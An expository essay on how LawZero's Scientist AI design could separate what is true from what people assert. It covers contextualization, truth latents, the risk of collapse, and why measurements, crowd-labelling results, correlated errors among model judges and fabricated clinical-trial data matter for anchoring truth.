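# Measurements, program runs and proofs as anchors for truth in AI world models trained on human text

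## Telling what is said from what is true in a learned world model

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a learned model that assigns probabilities to statements about the world, such as that it will rain in Montreal tomorrow, that a drug lowers blood pressure, or that a theorem holds. Most of the material such a model could learn from is text, and nearly all text is testimony, meaning that its content reaches the model because a person asserted it. People often assert something because it is true, but they also do so because they are mistaken, loyal to a group, or selling something. A model that learns only from assertions can therefore become very good at predicting what people say while remaining unreliable about what is true.

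One proposed remedy is to give the model some evidence that is not anyone's assertion, such as instrument readings, experimental data, program outputs and formal proofs. This is central to Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the Montreal non-profit he founded. For safety reasons, Bengio wants a predictor that people can use to find out whether a planned action would cause harm, rather than what people would say about it. He and his co-authors first set out the idea in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The fullest statement so far is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which turns the idea into numbered definitions and requirements.

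### What a text predictor learns

Developers first train a large language model, which is a neural network, to predict the next word of a passage. The model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and developers adjust it to raise the probability of the actual word. Because many kinds of people wrote the passages, the model learns to continue text as different writers would, depending on the prompt. After the words "As every member of the Flat Earth Society knows, the Earth is", it scores better by predicting "flat" than "round".

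LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that a language model's probabilities measure how likely a continuation is, not how likely the claim in the text is to be true. Adding "only make true statements" to the prompt does not solve this problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio and his co-authors, points out that people who receive such a request still lie and make mistakes, so a faithful imitation of the text that follows it will contain falsehoods too.

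Much of what people write is accurate, so a language model that predicts it well must have learned a lot about the world. But the training objective rewards telling accurate text from inaccurate text only where the difference helps to predict words. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the general problem of getting a model's best estimate of something its training data never show, which they called "eliciting latent knowledge".

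### Latent variables, priors and posteriors

A latent variable is a quantity that a model has to infer because the data do not show it directly. When a doctor infers an infection from a rash and a fever, the infection is latent. Scientist AI treats truth in the same way. The data contain a person's words, and whether those words are true is one of several unobserved causes of the person writing them. The truth latent is the variable that represents whether a given claim is true, regardless of who asserts it.

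Inference about latent variables runs on Bayes' rule. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the data come in, and the posterior is its probability afterwards:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

H is the hypothesis and D is the data. P(H) is the prior and P(H | D) is the posterior. P(D | H) is the likelihood, which is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. P(D) is the probability of the data averaged over the hypothesis and its rivals.

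LawZero's example of the kind of answer it wants is a probability of 0.05 for the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030". Take 0.05 as the prior, and suppose that on the day a resident writes that it is raining. If she would write this with probability 0.95 on a wet day and 0.01 on a dry one, the posterior is 0.0475 / (0.0475 + 0.0095), or about 0.83. Now suppose instead that she posts the same line as a New Year's Day joke, with probability 0.95 whatever the weather. The posterior is then 0.05, the same as the prior. The sentence's worth as evidence depends on how much more likely she is to write it when it is true than when it is false. A model can't learn this from the sentence itself, so it has to learn it from elsewhere, as part of learning source reliability, the probability that a given source's assertion is true.

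Bengio and colleagues apply the rule on a much larger scale. Their hypotheses are whole causal models, in effect programs that compute each fact about the world from its causes. They propose a broad prior, for example one that gives shorter programs more weight. Conditioning the prior P₀ on a dataset Dₙ of n records gives the posterior Pₙ, which assigns a probability to any statement, including statements that no record contains. No computer can do this calculation exactly, so a neural network has to approximate it. The posterior can also be wrong if there is too little data or the prior is bad. Bengio and colleagues call the system honest because its answers follow from the prior and the data, regardless of what effects the answers might have, so an honest answer can still be wrong.

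### The Scientist AI pipeline

The unit of data is a statement that is either true or false. "Hello!" is not one, and on the usual reading neither is "Red is the best color", but "Yoshua uttered Hello!" is. Turning raw text and data into such statements, each with its origin marked, is the step that Bengio and colleagues call contextualization. Their Definition 3.22 allows two kinds of record:

- A factual observation gives a directly measured value, the output of an executed computation, or a proven statement.
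- A communication act records that a named source uttered something, with the source, the venue and the date. It commits the dataset to the utterance and leaves the truth of the content open.

Most text becomes communication acts, the default for anything short of a direct measurement, a computation or a proof. Every record in the finished dataset should therefore be true, even where the claim inside it is false. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of Ptolemy, who wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth. The record that he wrote this is true even though his claim is false. Bengio (2025) called the step a "truthification pipeline" in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk given the year before the formal paper.

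Statements about the world and records of communication acts have visibly different formats. The format for statements about the world, called factual syntax, is used both for verified observations and for hypotheses whose truth the model has to infer. A user can ask whether something is true in factual syntax, or whether somebody would say it in the format of communication acts. An ordinary language model can answer only the second kind of question, however the user words it.

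A neural network called the Predictor then learns to estimate how likely statements are to be true. Given a statement y and context x, it returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x and the training data. The training loss is minimized when Q equals the Bayesian posterior on every query, so copying a writer's style does not by itself reduce the loss.

A generative model, the Explainer, works alongside the Predictor. It proposes latent statements that might explain the matter in question, and the Predictor assigns probabilities to them. Bengio and colleagues compare these latents to a proof sketch, since a conjecture that looks doubtful at first may look safe once each intermediate step has been written out and assessed. At run time, the system can draw several sets of latents and average the resulting predictions. During training, the Predictor's parameters also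 adjust through the latents, so it learns about matters that no record states.

The Explainer is free in most of what it proposes, but whenever a communication act asserts a claim x, Requirement 4.6 obliges it to include "x is true" among the latents. The requirement is there because verified statements alone would supply little training data in factual syntax, as Bengio conceded in his 2025 talk. With it, the Predictor has to assign a probability to the claim itself for every recorded assertion, whatever the subject.

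Finally, ordinary code withholds any prediction that the Predictor itself rates as too likely to cause harm.

### One claim, from web page to probability

Bengio and colleagues illustrate contextualization with a line from the Flat Earth Society's FAQ: "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²". The Society proposes this acceleration in place of gravity.

Contextualization turns the line about the Earth rushing upward into a communication act, which records that the Society's FAQ stated this in 2025. The dataset then contains a true statement about a web page. The claim itself does not qualify as a factual observation, because nobody has measured such motion.

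In training, the Predictor has to account for that record. The Explainer proposes latents, and Requirement 4.6 includes "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²" among them, in factual syntax. Other candidates might be that the writers share a mistaken belief, or that they need some account of why things fall. Bengio applied the same reasoning to the plainer claim that the Earth is flat in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He said that however many people make the claim, the model has a better explanation, which is that they are a group who hold false beliefs for psychological and cultural reasons. That explanation also fits the rest of the data about the planet.

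If the Flat Earth Society would publish the claim that the Earth accelerates upward whether or not it were true, then by Bayes' rule the publication barely changes the claim's probability, and other evidence has to settle the matter. Bengio and colleagues expect the posterior probability to be negligible because the claim is inconsistent with most of the data.

Some of that other evidence is more testimony, from physicists and pilots for instance, but some of it may include anchors. An anchor is an observation that depends on whether a claim is true by a route that does not pass through what people believe or say. Not every measurement is an anchor for a given claim. Timing a dropped ball does not help here, because ball and ground accelerate toward each other at 9.8 m/s² whether the ball falls or the ground rises. A gravimeter is unaffected by opinions about the shape of the Earth, and its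 reading rises by about half a percent when it is carried from the equator to a pole. A rigid disc accelerating upward at one rate would give the same reading everywhere.

The Predictor should now give a probability near zero when a user puts the claim to it in factual syntax, and a probability near one when the user asks in the other format whether the Society's FAQ makes the claim. The answers don't contradict each other, because only the first is about whether the claim is true.

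### Collapse

Requirement 4.6 guarantees a variable with the right name, but not with the right meaning. Training adjusts a latent so that it helps to explain the records. Where the records are all assertions, a latent that tracks "people of this sort say x" may explain them about as well as one that tracks x. Collapse is the failure in which the truth latent comes to mean "people say this" instead of "this is so". The Predictor then still answers questions in the factual format, but its answers are about opinion.

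Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate the difference with a thought experiment in which someone floods the internet with text saying that the Earth is flat. The table gives invented figures for two corpora. "People say x" is the probability that a randomly chosen source on the subject asserts x.

| Corpus | "People say the Earth is flat" | "The Earth is flat", truth latent intact | "The Earth is flat", after collapse |
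|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flood | 0.02 | near 0 | 0.02 |
| After the flood | 0.95 | near 0 | 0.95 |

Before the flood, the two models are hard to tell apart. Most people are right about the shape of the Earth, so a model that reports opinion gives nearly the right answer and would pass a test made up of well-known facts. The difference appears only where common belief differs from the truth. Bengio and colleagues propose related tests that put the same claim to the Predictor in both formats and check that its answers hold up under paraphrase, translation and contradiction. Even a clear gap between the two answers is not conclusive, because a latent that had come to mean "reputable sources say this" would survive the flood in the table while still representing what people say.

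Fornasiere and colleagues conclude that in a contextualized dataset each new flat-Earth page tells the model more about the people who write such pages, without necessarily moving it towards their view. Under Bayes' rule, an assertion is evidence for its content unless the model has reason to think the source would have made it whether or not it was true. A label that reads "somebody said this" doesn't provide that reason, which has to come from the prior or from the rest of the data, including the anchors. So contextualization makes the "near 0" in the bottom row possible, but the other evidence has to produce it.

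Bengio and colleagues say only that Requirement 4.6 helps to prevent collapse, by making the model represent separately whether a claim is true. On their account, the meaning of that representation depends on the many constraints a single latent has to fit at once. They call this semantic anchoring, a broader term than "anchor" as defined above, because the constraints include paraphrases, translations and the assertions of many authors in many languages, as well as measurements and deductions. After his 2025 talk, a listener asked Bengio which part of the programme might prove hardest, and he named the possibility that a latent's meaning drifts. He had arguments against it but could not completely rule it out. He suggested comparing the latent's meaning with that of a normal language model. This would catch gross misreadings of a sentence, but it is less clear that it would catch collapse,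 since the language model also learned from what people say.

### What the 2026 design leaves open

Contextualization exists only as a list of requirements, and Bengio and colleagues say they supply no finished algorithm for it. Much depends on that missing algorithm, which must read an enormous body of text and data and decide which records count as verified. If it files a real measurement as a communication act, the model loses some evidence. Filing a falsehood as a factual observation is much worse, because a Bayesian model gives probability one to any statement it has conditioned on, and later evidence cannot lower that. This is why the default is cautious and why Bengio and colleagues advise running data-quality checks and abstaining more often in critical uses.

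The border between the two kinds of record is also less sharp in the examples than in the definition. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, and LawZero's explainer gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Both are conclusions that scientists drew from many observations, not readings, program outputs or proofs. Yet Bengio and colleagues write in the same 2026 paper that scientific theories which reach the dataset through communication should count as communication acts. In his talk, Bengio counted even the claims of a scientific paper as communication acts, so it is somewhat unclear how published data should be classified. Treating all such claims as communication acts protects the dataset better but leaves fewer facts in it.

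Remark 3.27 rules out building the Predictor on top of a pretrained language model. Such a model has already learned from text that doesn't distinguish what is said from what is true, and the 2025 paper gave avoiding human-imitating tendencies as a reason to train from scratch. Fornasiere and colleagues accordingly start their network from random values. The Predictor must therefore learn the meaning of ordinary language from contextualized data alone. Bengio and colleagues argue that it will, partly because existing language models have linguistic skill and, they claim, a good Predictor would retain the same predictive power. They add that experiments starting from a pretrained model could still yield useful evidence about the approach. They leave empirical tests of contextualization and of their assumptions about meaning to future work.

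Whether the remedy can do what Bengio wants depends on two questions. The first is how much anchoring a model needs before its truth latents follow the truth rather than the consensus, given that verified statements will be a small part of any realistic dataset. The second is whether a model that has learned to separate truth from testimony where anchors exist can also do so in text-only domains, where it has assertions but no anchors. Bengio and colleagues assume that it can, and say that experiments must check this assumption. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that these domains include history, psychology and what people actually want, and they cover most of what anyone would like to ask.

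## How an observation that nobody asserted separates truth from common belief

A toy model shows what an anchor can do that more text cannot. Take claims of the form "this species of mushroom is poisonous", in a region where people write a lot about mushrooms. T is whether the claim is true, and B is whether people there commonly believe it to be true or false. Each report comes from a resident who passes on the common belief but misstates it 10% of the time, through a slip or a joke. The reports therefore depend on T only through B.

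Most training text is produced in a similar way. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes a chain in which the world is in some state, a writer has a belief about that state, and the writer puts the belief into words, guided by their desires and intentions.

### Two models that fit the same testimony

We can compare two hypotheses about the region. In model 1, B always equals T, perhaps because people have eaten the local mushrooms for centuries and learned from the results. In model 2, B is independent of T, perhaps because people follow folklore that every red species is poisonous, when colour has nothing to do with poison. In both models, T and B each have a 50% chance of being yes.

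Suppose n residents write about one species and k of them call it poisonous. If B is yes, these reports have probability 0.9^k × 0.1^(n−k). If B is no, they have probability 0.1^k × 0.9^(n−k). Since B is yes half the time in either model,

P(reports) = ½ × 0.9^k × 0.1^(n−k) + ½ × 0.1^k × 0.9^(n−k)

T does not appear in the formula, so the two models give the same likelihood for every n and k. The same holds for reports about a hundred species, because the likelihoods multiply. So no amount of testimony changes the odds between the two models.

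The models still give different probabilities for the mushrooms. If eight residents out of ten call a species poisonous, the odds that B is yes are 9^6 to 1, or 531,441 to 1. The species is then almost certainly poisonous under model 1, but the probability is still 0.5 under model 2. A predictor that considers the two models equally likely puts the probability at about 0.75, and even a million more reports would not change that.

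Bengio and colleagues argue that factual variables should be favored anyway, though they state this as an assumption for experiments to test (Assumption 4.10). What people say usually depends on how the world is, and a single fact, such as a compound having a certain property, can explain what many sources say in many contexts. A causal model that contains the fact should therefore give the recorded assertions a higher probability than a model that treats each assertion as unexplained. The argument looks sound for that comparison, but it gives no reason to prefer T to B, because B is also a single variable that explains many reports and it accounts for the mushroom reports exactly as well as T does.

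A prior that favours short programs doesn't clearly help either. Model 1 can merge its two variables into one, because they are always equal. Model 2 can drop T, because it doesn't use T to produce the reports. The two shortened programs then differ only in the name of their one variable. A model has collapsed if this variable is named "the mushroom is poisonous" but stands for local opinion.

### Adding a measurement

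Suppose a chemist who knows nothing of the local folklore assays one specimen of each species, and her result Z equals T 95% of the time. Suppose also that there are enough reports to make B clear. Under model 1, Z agrees with B whenever the assay is right, which has probability 0.95. Under model 2, B predicts the assay result no better than a coin toss, so they agree with probability 0.5. Each agreement multiplies the odds for model 1 by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, and each disagreement multiplies them by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1.

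Ten agreements across ten species give 1.9^10, or about 613 to 1 in favour of model 1. Eight agreements and two disagreements give 1.9^8 × 0.1^2, or about 1.7 to 1.

The second result fits neither model well. Model 1 predicts one disagreement in twenty and model 2 predicts one in two, but the assays produced one in five. A model 3, in which common belief is right with probability q, predicts agreement with probability 0.95q + 0.05(1 − q), or 0.05 + 0.9q. Setting this to 0.8 gives q of about 0.83. With that value, model 3 makes the ten results about 4 times as probable as model 1 does and about 7 times as probable as model 2 does. This comparison somewhat overstates the support for model 3, because q was chosen to fit the data. If every value of q from 0 to 1 gets equal weight in advance, these ratios fall to about 1.3 and 2.3, so ten assays are too few to settle much.

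The anchors are useful beyond the ten species because they let the predictor estimate q. For a species that nobody has assayed, the predictor can then treat common belief as evidence of a certain strength. Further assays of other species will improve its estimate of that strength, which further reports could never do. This assumes that residents are about as reliable on the new species as on the old ones.

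The measurements need to cover different claims. Ten assays of a single species, all agreeing with common belief, favour model 1 by only about 2 to 1, because under model 2 the belief about any one species is right half the time by luck. The reports needn't be numerous. With one resident's report per species, each agreement with the assay multiplies the odds of model 1 over model 2 by 1.72, and each disagreement multiplies them by 0.28.

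### The condition on the measurement's errors

The calculation used the assay's error rate, but the error rate is not what makes the assay an anchor. An assay that was right only 80% of the time would also separate the models, just more slowly. The condition that does the work is that, given T, the errors of Z are independent of B:

P(Z | T, B) = P(Z | T)

In words, once you know the truth about a species, knowing what people believe about it doesn't help you predict the assay result. A person who has never heard the folklore can satisfy this condition, and an instrument can violate it if its makers calibrated it against local opinion.

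Suppose a local who knows which species is in the tube has to judge the assay's faint final colour by eye. With probability λ he writes down the result he expects, which is B. Otherwise he reads the colour properly and is right 95% of the time. The table shows the effect, and its last column gives the reliability that a predictor would infer for common belief after many assays if common belief were worthless and the predictor treated the readings as independent of B.

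| λ | Agreement with B if B always equals T | Agreement with B if B is worthless | Odds for model 1 after ten agreements | Inferred reliability of a worthless belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 613 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.975 | 0.75 | 14 to 1 | 78% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 0.95 | 1.6 to 1 | 100% |

In the bottom row, the folklore is worthless and the reader relies heavily on it, yet his readings agree with it exactly as often as honest readings would if the folklore were perfect. Collecting more readings only makes the predictor more confident in the wrong conclusion. But disagreements occur only when he reads the colour properly, so each one still counts 0.1 to 1 against model 1, whatever the value of λ.

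Medical statisticians have studied the same problem, with a new diagnostic test in place of common belief, an established reference test in place of the assay, and the patient's true condition as T. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, explains that researchers can calculate the new test's accuracy exactly if they know the reference test's accuracy and the two tests err independently given the patient's condition. Without independence, they can only narrow it to a range. Similarly, in the mushroom example, if the recorded results are wrong 5% of the time, counting the reader's errors, then 80% agreement means that common belief is right between 75% and 85% of the time, however the errors are related. So an independently established total error rate limits how far off the estimate can be. But the leaning reader's total error rate isn't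 5%; in the bottom row of the table, where the folklore is worthless, it is about 45%.

Independent and shared errors also bias the naive comparison in different directions. A belief that is right 83% of the time agrees with the independent assay only 80% of the time, so independent random error in the anchor makes testimony look slightly less accurate than it is. Shared error can make testimony look more accurate than it is. Obradović calls the assumption that the new test is more likely than not to repeat the reference test's errors a "tendency to wrongly agree". This assumption is plausible when both tests use the same kind of sample, such as a nasal swab.

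It is much safer for contextualization to record a measurement as a test result than as the fact the test indicates. The record "the assay of species 14 was positive" allows for an error in the assay, whereas the model would condition on "species 14 is poisonous" as certain. The simulation study *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence biases the accuracy estimates, but is still much better than treating an imperfect test as infallible. The phrase "a directly measured value" in Bengio and colleagues' definition could cover either wording.

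### Crowd labelling without a gold standard

Companies pay crowds of online workers to label pictures or translate words, and they want to know which workers are good. One way to find out is to include items whose correct labels they already trust, called a gold standard. Several algorithms try to avoid that expense by rating workers on how well they agree with each other. Della Penna and Reid (2012) proved in *Crowd & Prejudice* that such algorithms can't be relied on.

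Della Penna and Reid set the problem up as a game. The true label of an item is Y. Every worker receives a signal U, the "prejudice", which carries no information about Y and has a different distribution from Y. Informed workers also receive a signal I, which does carry information about Y. All workers submit labels without seeing each other's. Any worker can submit the prejudice or a random label, and an informed worker can also submit the informative signal truthfully. Each wants the algorithm to classify him as informed, because that gets him more work. The algorithm receives only the submitted labels. Della Penna and Reid consider algorithms that succeed in the favourable case, where most workers are informed and truthful and the uninformed ones guess at random. To their knowledge, this includes every algorithm that others had proposed.

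In one example, a professor has teaching assistants grade exams and grades none herself. If the assistants expect to be judged by how well they agree with each other, and each thinks the others may favour neat handwriting, each has a reason to favour it too, even those who know the subject. Everyone grading by handwriting is an equilibrium, meaning that no assistant gains by changing strategy alone. In a second equilibrium everyone guesses, and in a third the informed assistants grade truthfully and the rest guess.

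The impossibility proof compares two situations. In the first, all workers are informed and truthful. In the second, they all report the prejudice, which has the same distribution as the truthful labels in the first. The algorithm therefore receives identical labels in both. If it classifies everyone as informed and truthful, it fails in the second situation, and if it doesn't, it fails in the first.

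This is the argument of models 1 and 2 again, with motives added. The motives may not apply to people who write web pages, since no algorithm pays them to agree, though they have other reasons to repeat what their neighbours say. The impossibility holds either way, because it requires only that two situations produce the same labels, for whatever reason. As written, the formal set-up has each worker draw the prejudice separately, which suits a single item. Over many items, the argument needs a prejudice that, like handwriting, varies from item to item and is common to the workers.

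The result no longer holds when the algorithm has a gold standard, a set of trusted labels, because workers who report the prejudice will contradict some of those labels and truthful workers mostly won't. Once the algorithm has classified one worker, it can classify others who labelled the same items, then those who share items with them, and so on through the crowd, provided the items overlap enough. Informed workers then do best by being truthful. Della Penna and Reid say a small gold standard is generally sufficient, but they give no figure.

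They add that access to the prejudice itself would also be enough, since the algorithm could then recognise the workers who follow it. This works because the prejudice is assumed to be uninformative, but a world model with a complete handbook of mushroom folklore would still have to find out whether the folklore was right.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, extended the argument about incentives. In their model, a student grading another's essay can make the effort to read it carefully or just glance at its length and formatting. They proved that if a scheme pays graders only by comparing their reports, and its operator doesn't know in advance how the signals are distributed, it can't guarantee that careful, honest grading is the equilibrium that pays everyone best. Occasionally comparing students' grades with a trusted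 grader's restores honest grading, even if the trusted grades are noisy, as long as they are unbiased. Paying a flat sum whenever there is no trusted grade requires fewer trusted grades than paying students by comparing their reports in those cases, at least for all the applicable schemes they knew of.

### Three independent views

A positive theorem about hidden variables shows more exactly what an anchor contributes. Call an observed variable a view of a hidden class if its distribution can depend on the class. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2008), which builds on earlier work by J. Kruskal, shows that if three views are independent of each other given the class, their joint distribution determines how common each class is and how each view behaves in each class. It doesn't determine which name goes with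 which class. The number of classes must be known in advance, and each view must have enough possible values for that number. The theorem holds "generically", which means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero. One exception is when a view behaves identically in every class and so gives no information about the class.

Counting unknowns partly explains why three views are needed. If the class and the views are all yes-or-no, the model has one unknown for how common the class is and two for each view. Two views therefore give five unknowns, but their joint distribution supplies only three independent numbers. Three views give seven unknowns and seven independent numbers.

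Suppose three sources are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time and err independently, on claims of which half are true. A statistician who sees only their answers will find that the first two agree on 74% of claims, the first and last on 66%, and the last two on 62%. Let c be twice a source's accuracy minus one. For any pair, twice the agreement rate minus one equals the product of their values of c, which gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For the first source, c² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so c is either 0.8 or −0.8, and its accuracy is either 90% or 10%. If it is 10%, all three sources are usually wrong, and the answers alone can't rule that out. The statistician has to assume that the sources do better than chance, or check one of them.

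When each pair of three mushroom writers agrees 82% of the time, the same calculation gives each writer an accuracy of 90%. It gives this result under both model 1 and model 2, although in model 2 the writers are right about the mushrooms only half the time. The theorem still holds, because the writers are independent given B but not given T. The calculation therefore recovers B as the hidden class, and the writers do report B with 90% accuracy.

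However many writers there are, together they provide only one view of T, and the assay provides a second. Two views would not be enough if nobody knew the accuracy of either, because 80% agreement could come from a perfect assay and folklore that is right 80% of the time, or from perfect folklore and an assay that is right 80% of the time. In the mushroom example, the assay's known 95% accuracy supplied the missing information. A second assay that goes wrong for unrelated reasons would also supply it, since there would then be three views of T. If the chemist knows that her assay does better than chance, she can also rule out the mirror-image solution, in which true and false are swapped.

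### When independent sources are enough

One may object that real sources disagree and that many of them have separate access to the facts, so the pattern of agreement should reveal which sources are reliable without any anchors. The three-views theorem shows that this can be right, and some practical systems depend on it.

In *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration*, Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues (2012) treat truth as a latent variable and infer it together with the quality of each source, using no labelled examples. In their example, three websites list the cast of a Harry Potter film. One gives three correct names, another gives only Daniel Radcliffe, and an unreliable site adds Johnny Depp. A majority vote removes Depp but also Rupert Grint, a correct name that only one site lists. Their model separately estimates how often a source omits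 true facts and how often it asserts false ones, so it can discount an omission by a site that is merely incomplete. It outperformed earlier methods on data about book authors and film directors, but to show this, Zhao and colleagues had to compare its output with a table of correct answers that people had compiled.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a similar success with language models as the sources, using their agreement to pick the right solution from several candidates. On AIME-2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, choosing the answer that different models agreed on scored 56.7%, compared with 36.7% for choosing one model's most frequent answer. The paper attributes the gain to the models making different errors, but it also finds that they share some errors, which consensus can't remove.

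So the objection is right when at least three sources, or groups of sources, make errors independently of one another given the truth, and there is reason to think they do better than chance. Two opposing camps don't meet these conditions. If they agree on 80% of claims, at least one camp is wrong about each remaining claim, but their reports don't show which.

It also doesn't help much that the writers never met, because people can make the same mistake independently. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) includes the difficulty of the item itself among the causes of labelling error. In its example, two people check the false claim "A recent study proves that coffee cures depression" and, without copying each other, both mark it unverifiable because it is hard to classify.

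How much this matters in practice is easiest to see where researchers already know the right answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, made ten judges out of five language models by giving each model two different prompts, and had every judge decide which of two responses was better. The average correlation ρ between the errors of two judges was 0.21. They convert n correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones with the formula

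n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which gives about 3.5 for the ten judges. The formula also has a ceiling of 1/ρ, so at this level of correlation even a thousand judges would carry about as much independent evidence as five.

More accurate judges still made correlated errors. Three frontier models from three companies were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors are more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the developer made little difference among frontier models. Mixing frontier models with weaker open ones did help. Six frontier models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and a mixed group of eleven was equivalent to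 3.8. These numbers come from models, so they don't carry over to human testimony, but they show that different names and makers are weak evidence of independence.

A statistical model that allows for shared errors may fail to identify them from the reports alone, as medical researchers have found with diagnostic tests. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) cites work by Albert and Dodd showing that models with different assumptions about shared errors can fit the data equally well and yet give different estimates of accuracy. In *Latent Class Analysis* (2021), a study of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues note that it is very difficult to tell the competing models apart with ten tests or fewer, and that most such studies have three to five. From simulations and two real datasets, they concluded that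 where the disease is rare, researchers need a trusted diagnosis for at least some of the patients. More sources would make the models easier to distinguish, but an error that all the sources share would still look like a correct answer. Hossain and colleagues could calculate their correlations only because they had trusted labels to compare the ten judges with.

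## Sensor readings and experimental data

In the mushroom example, the predictor received the chemist's assay as a clean result with a known error rate. Real measurements first pass through several people and pieces of software, each of which can change what the final record is evidence for.

### From a patient's arm to a training record

In a trial of a drug for high blood pressure, a nurse wraps a cuff around a patient's arm. As the cuff deflates, a sensor turns the pressure inside it into a voltage many times a second. The nurse's hopes for the drug can affect when and how she takes the reading, but the voltages come from the cuff. The raw log can be used to verify which signals the device produced and when, but not whose arm was in the cuff, because a person typed in the patient's number.

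The monitor converts the voltages into millimetres of mercury, using a calibration that a technician made against a reference instrument. Most automatic monitors then estimate the systolic pressure, the peak pressure of each heartbeat, from small oscillations in the cuff. Manufacturers typically fit the estimation formula to readings that trained people took with a stethoscope, so the displayed number depends partly on human judgment. That judgment is about blood pressure readings in general and is unlikely to favour the drug, so the reading can still meet the independence condition for the claim that the drug works, though not for the claim that stethoscope readings are accurate.

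The trial team then processes the readings, perhaps by averaging three of them and removing any that look impossible. It also decides which patients and outcomes to report. The team had already chosen to measure blood pressure, and *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) points out that what people observe and how they measure it depend on the questions they are asking. Publication reduces thousands of readings to a table of averages and a sentence about the drug. Software then copies some of this into a training dataset, and can drop a minus sign or read the wrong column in the process.

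| Record | What it certifies, if genuine | What people still have to vouch for |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log from the monitor | This device produced these signals at these times | Which patient wore the cuff, and that the device was working properly |
| Shared spreadsheet, one row per patient | The team released a file with these values | Also that the values came from the monitor, and which rows the team left out |
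| Table in the paper | The authors printed these averages | Also the calculations and the choice of outcomes |
| "The drug lowers blood pressure" | The authors drew this conclusion | Also the inference from these patients to others |

### Which records belong in factual syntax

Read strictly, the 2026 Scientist AI paper's definition of a factual observation covers only the raw log, which is a direct measurement, and anything that a program demonstrably computed from it. But Bengio and colleagues also write that the dataset will contain "scientific data proper", which will train the factual mode directly, and their examples include observations from medical studies. The spreadsheet would therefore seem to qualify. They also allow the designers of the contextualization pipeline to give some scientific statements a factual meaning, so the sentence about the drug could qualify too.

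That discretion may explain why they used "The Earth orbits the Sun" as their example of a verified fact, even though they count communicated theories as communication acts. Their stated reason for treating theories that way is to let the system weigh them against direct observations without having to accept the current consensus, and calling this theory a verified fact gives up that advantage.

The rule that would admit the example sentence could also admit false ones. A pipeline designer in 1500 who followed it would have entered "The Sun orbits the Earth" as a verified fact, and no later telescope reading could have lowered its probability. The example still has some merit, because hardly anyone doubts it and the Predictor has to learn what ordinary sentences mean in factual syntax. A million lines like "sensor 12 read 0.83 volts" would not teach it much about planets.

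Developers risk much less by treating the Earth's orbit as a hypothesis than by entering it as a fact. If the astronomical records in the dataset are as good as astronomers think, the posterior probability will be close to one anyway. If it isn't, the developers learn that something is wrong with the data or the model, which they would have missed if they had entered the answer themselves.

The safest policy is therefore to put the raw log in factual syntax, worded as a reading, and to treat the table and the sentence as communication acts. The spreadsheet should also be treated as one unless device logs tie its rows to the monitor. If a program computes that column 9 of the file has a mean of 138.2, that is still a factual observation about the file. Under Requirement 4.6, the Predictor must still consider whether each patient value the team asserts is true.

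### False data in clinical trials

Medical data show that treating the spreadsheet as fact would be risky. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020) examined 526 trials submitted between February 2017 and March 2020 to the journal Anaesthesia, where he was an editor. For 153 of them he obtained individual patient data, a spreadsheet with a row for each participant. For the other 373 he had the manuscript and its summary tables. He sorted and coloured the columns to find repeated sequences, looked for impossible values, and recalculated the statistics.

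He found false data in 67 of the 153 trials with spreadsheets (44%) and in 6 of the 373 without (2%). He called 40 of the 67 and 3 of the 6 "zombies", because he thought a journal would have had to retract them if the flaws had been discovered after publication.

The 44% comes from a selected group of trials, so it is not an estimate for trials in general. Until March 2019 Carlisle asked for spreadsheets mainly when a trial looked suspicious. After that the journal routinely asked for them, but only from authors in the countries that submitted most. The share was still above 40% among the later spreadsheets. "False" included wrong calculations as well as invented patients, and Carlisle acknowledges that the zombie category reflects his own opinion. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, which discusses similar checks on trials in spinal medicine, argues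 that such checks can reveal compromised data but that only an investigation can establish the reason.

Selection probably explains part of the gap between 44% and 2%, but false data are also harder to detect from summary tables. Of the 73 trials with false data, 61 had average baseline values that looked compatible with random allocation. Carlisle requested the spreadsheet for one trial after the journal had published it, and when he sorted its 536 rows by age, height and weight, he found copied segments. A model could in principle notice such patterns, but only if it receives the rows rather than just the table, so the rows are worth including even when they enter as communication acts.

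Other reviewers have also rejected many trials, though failing a screen doesn't prove that a trial's data are false. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* describes how Alfirevic and colleagues screened 374 trials in 18 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. They concluded that 95 of the trials should be excluded, which changed 14 of the reviews.

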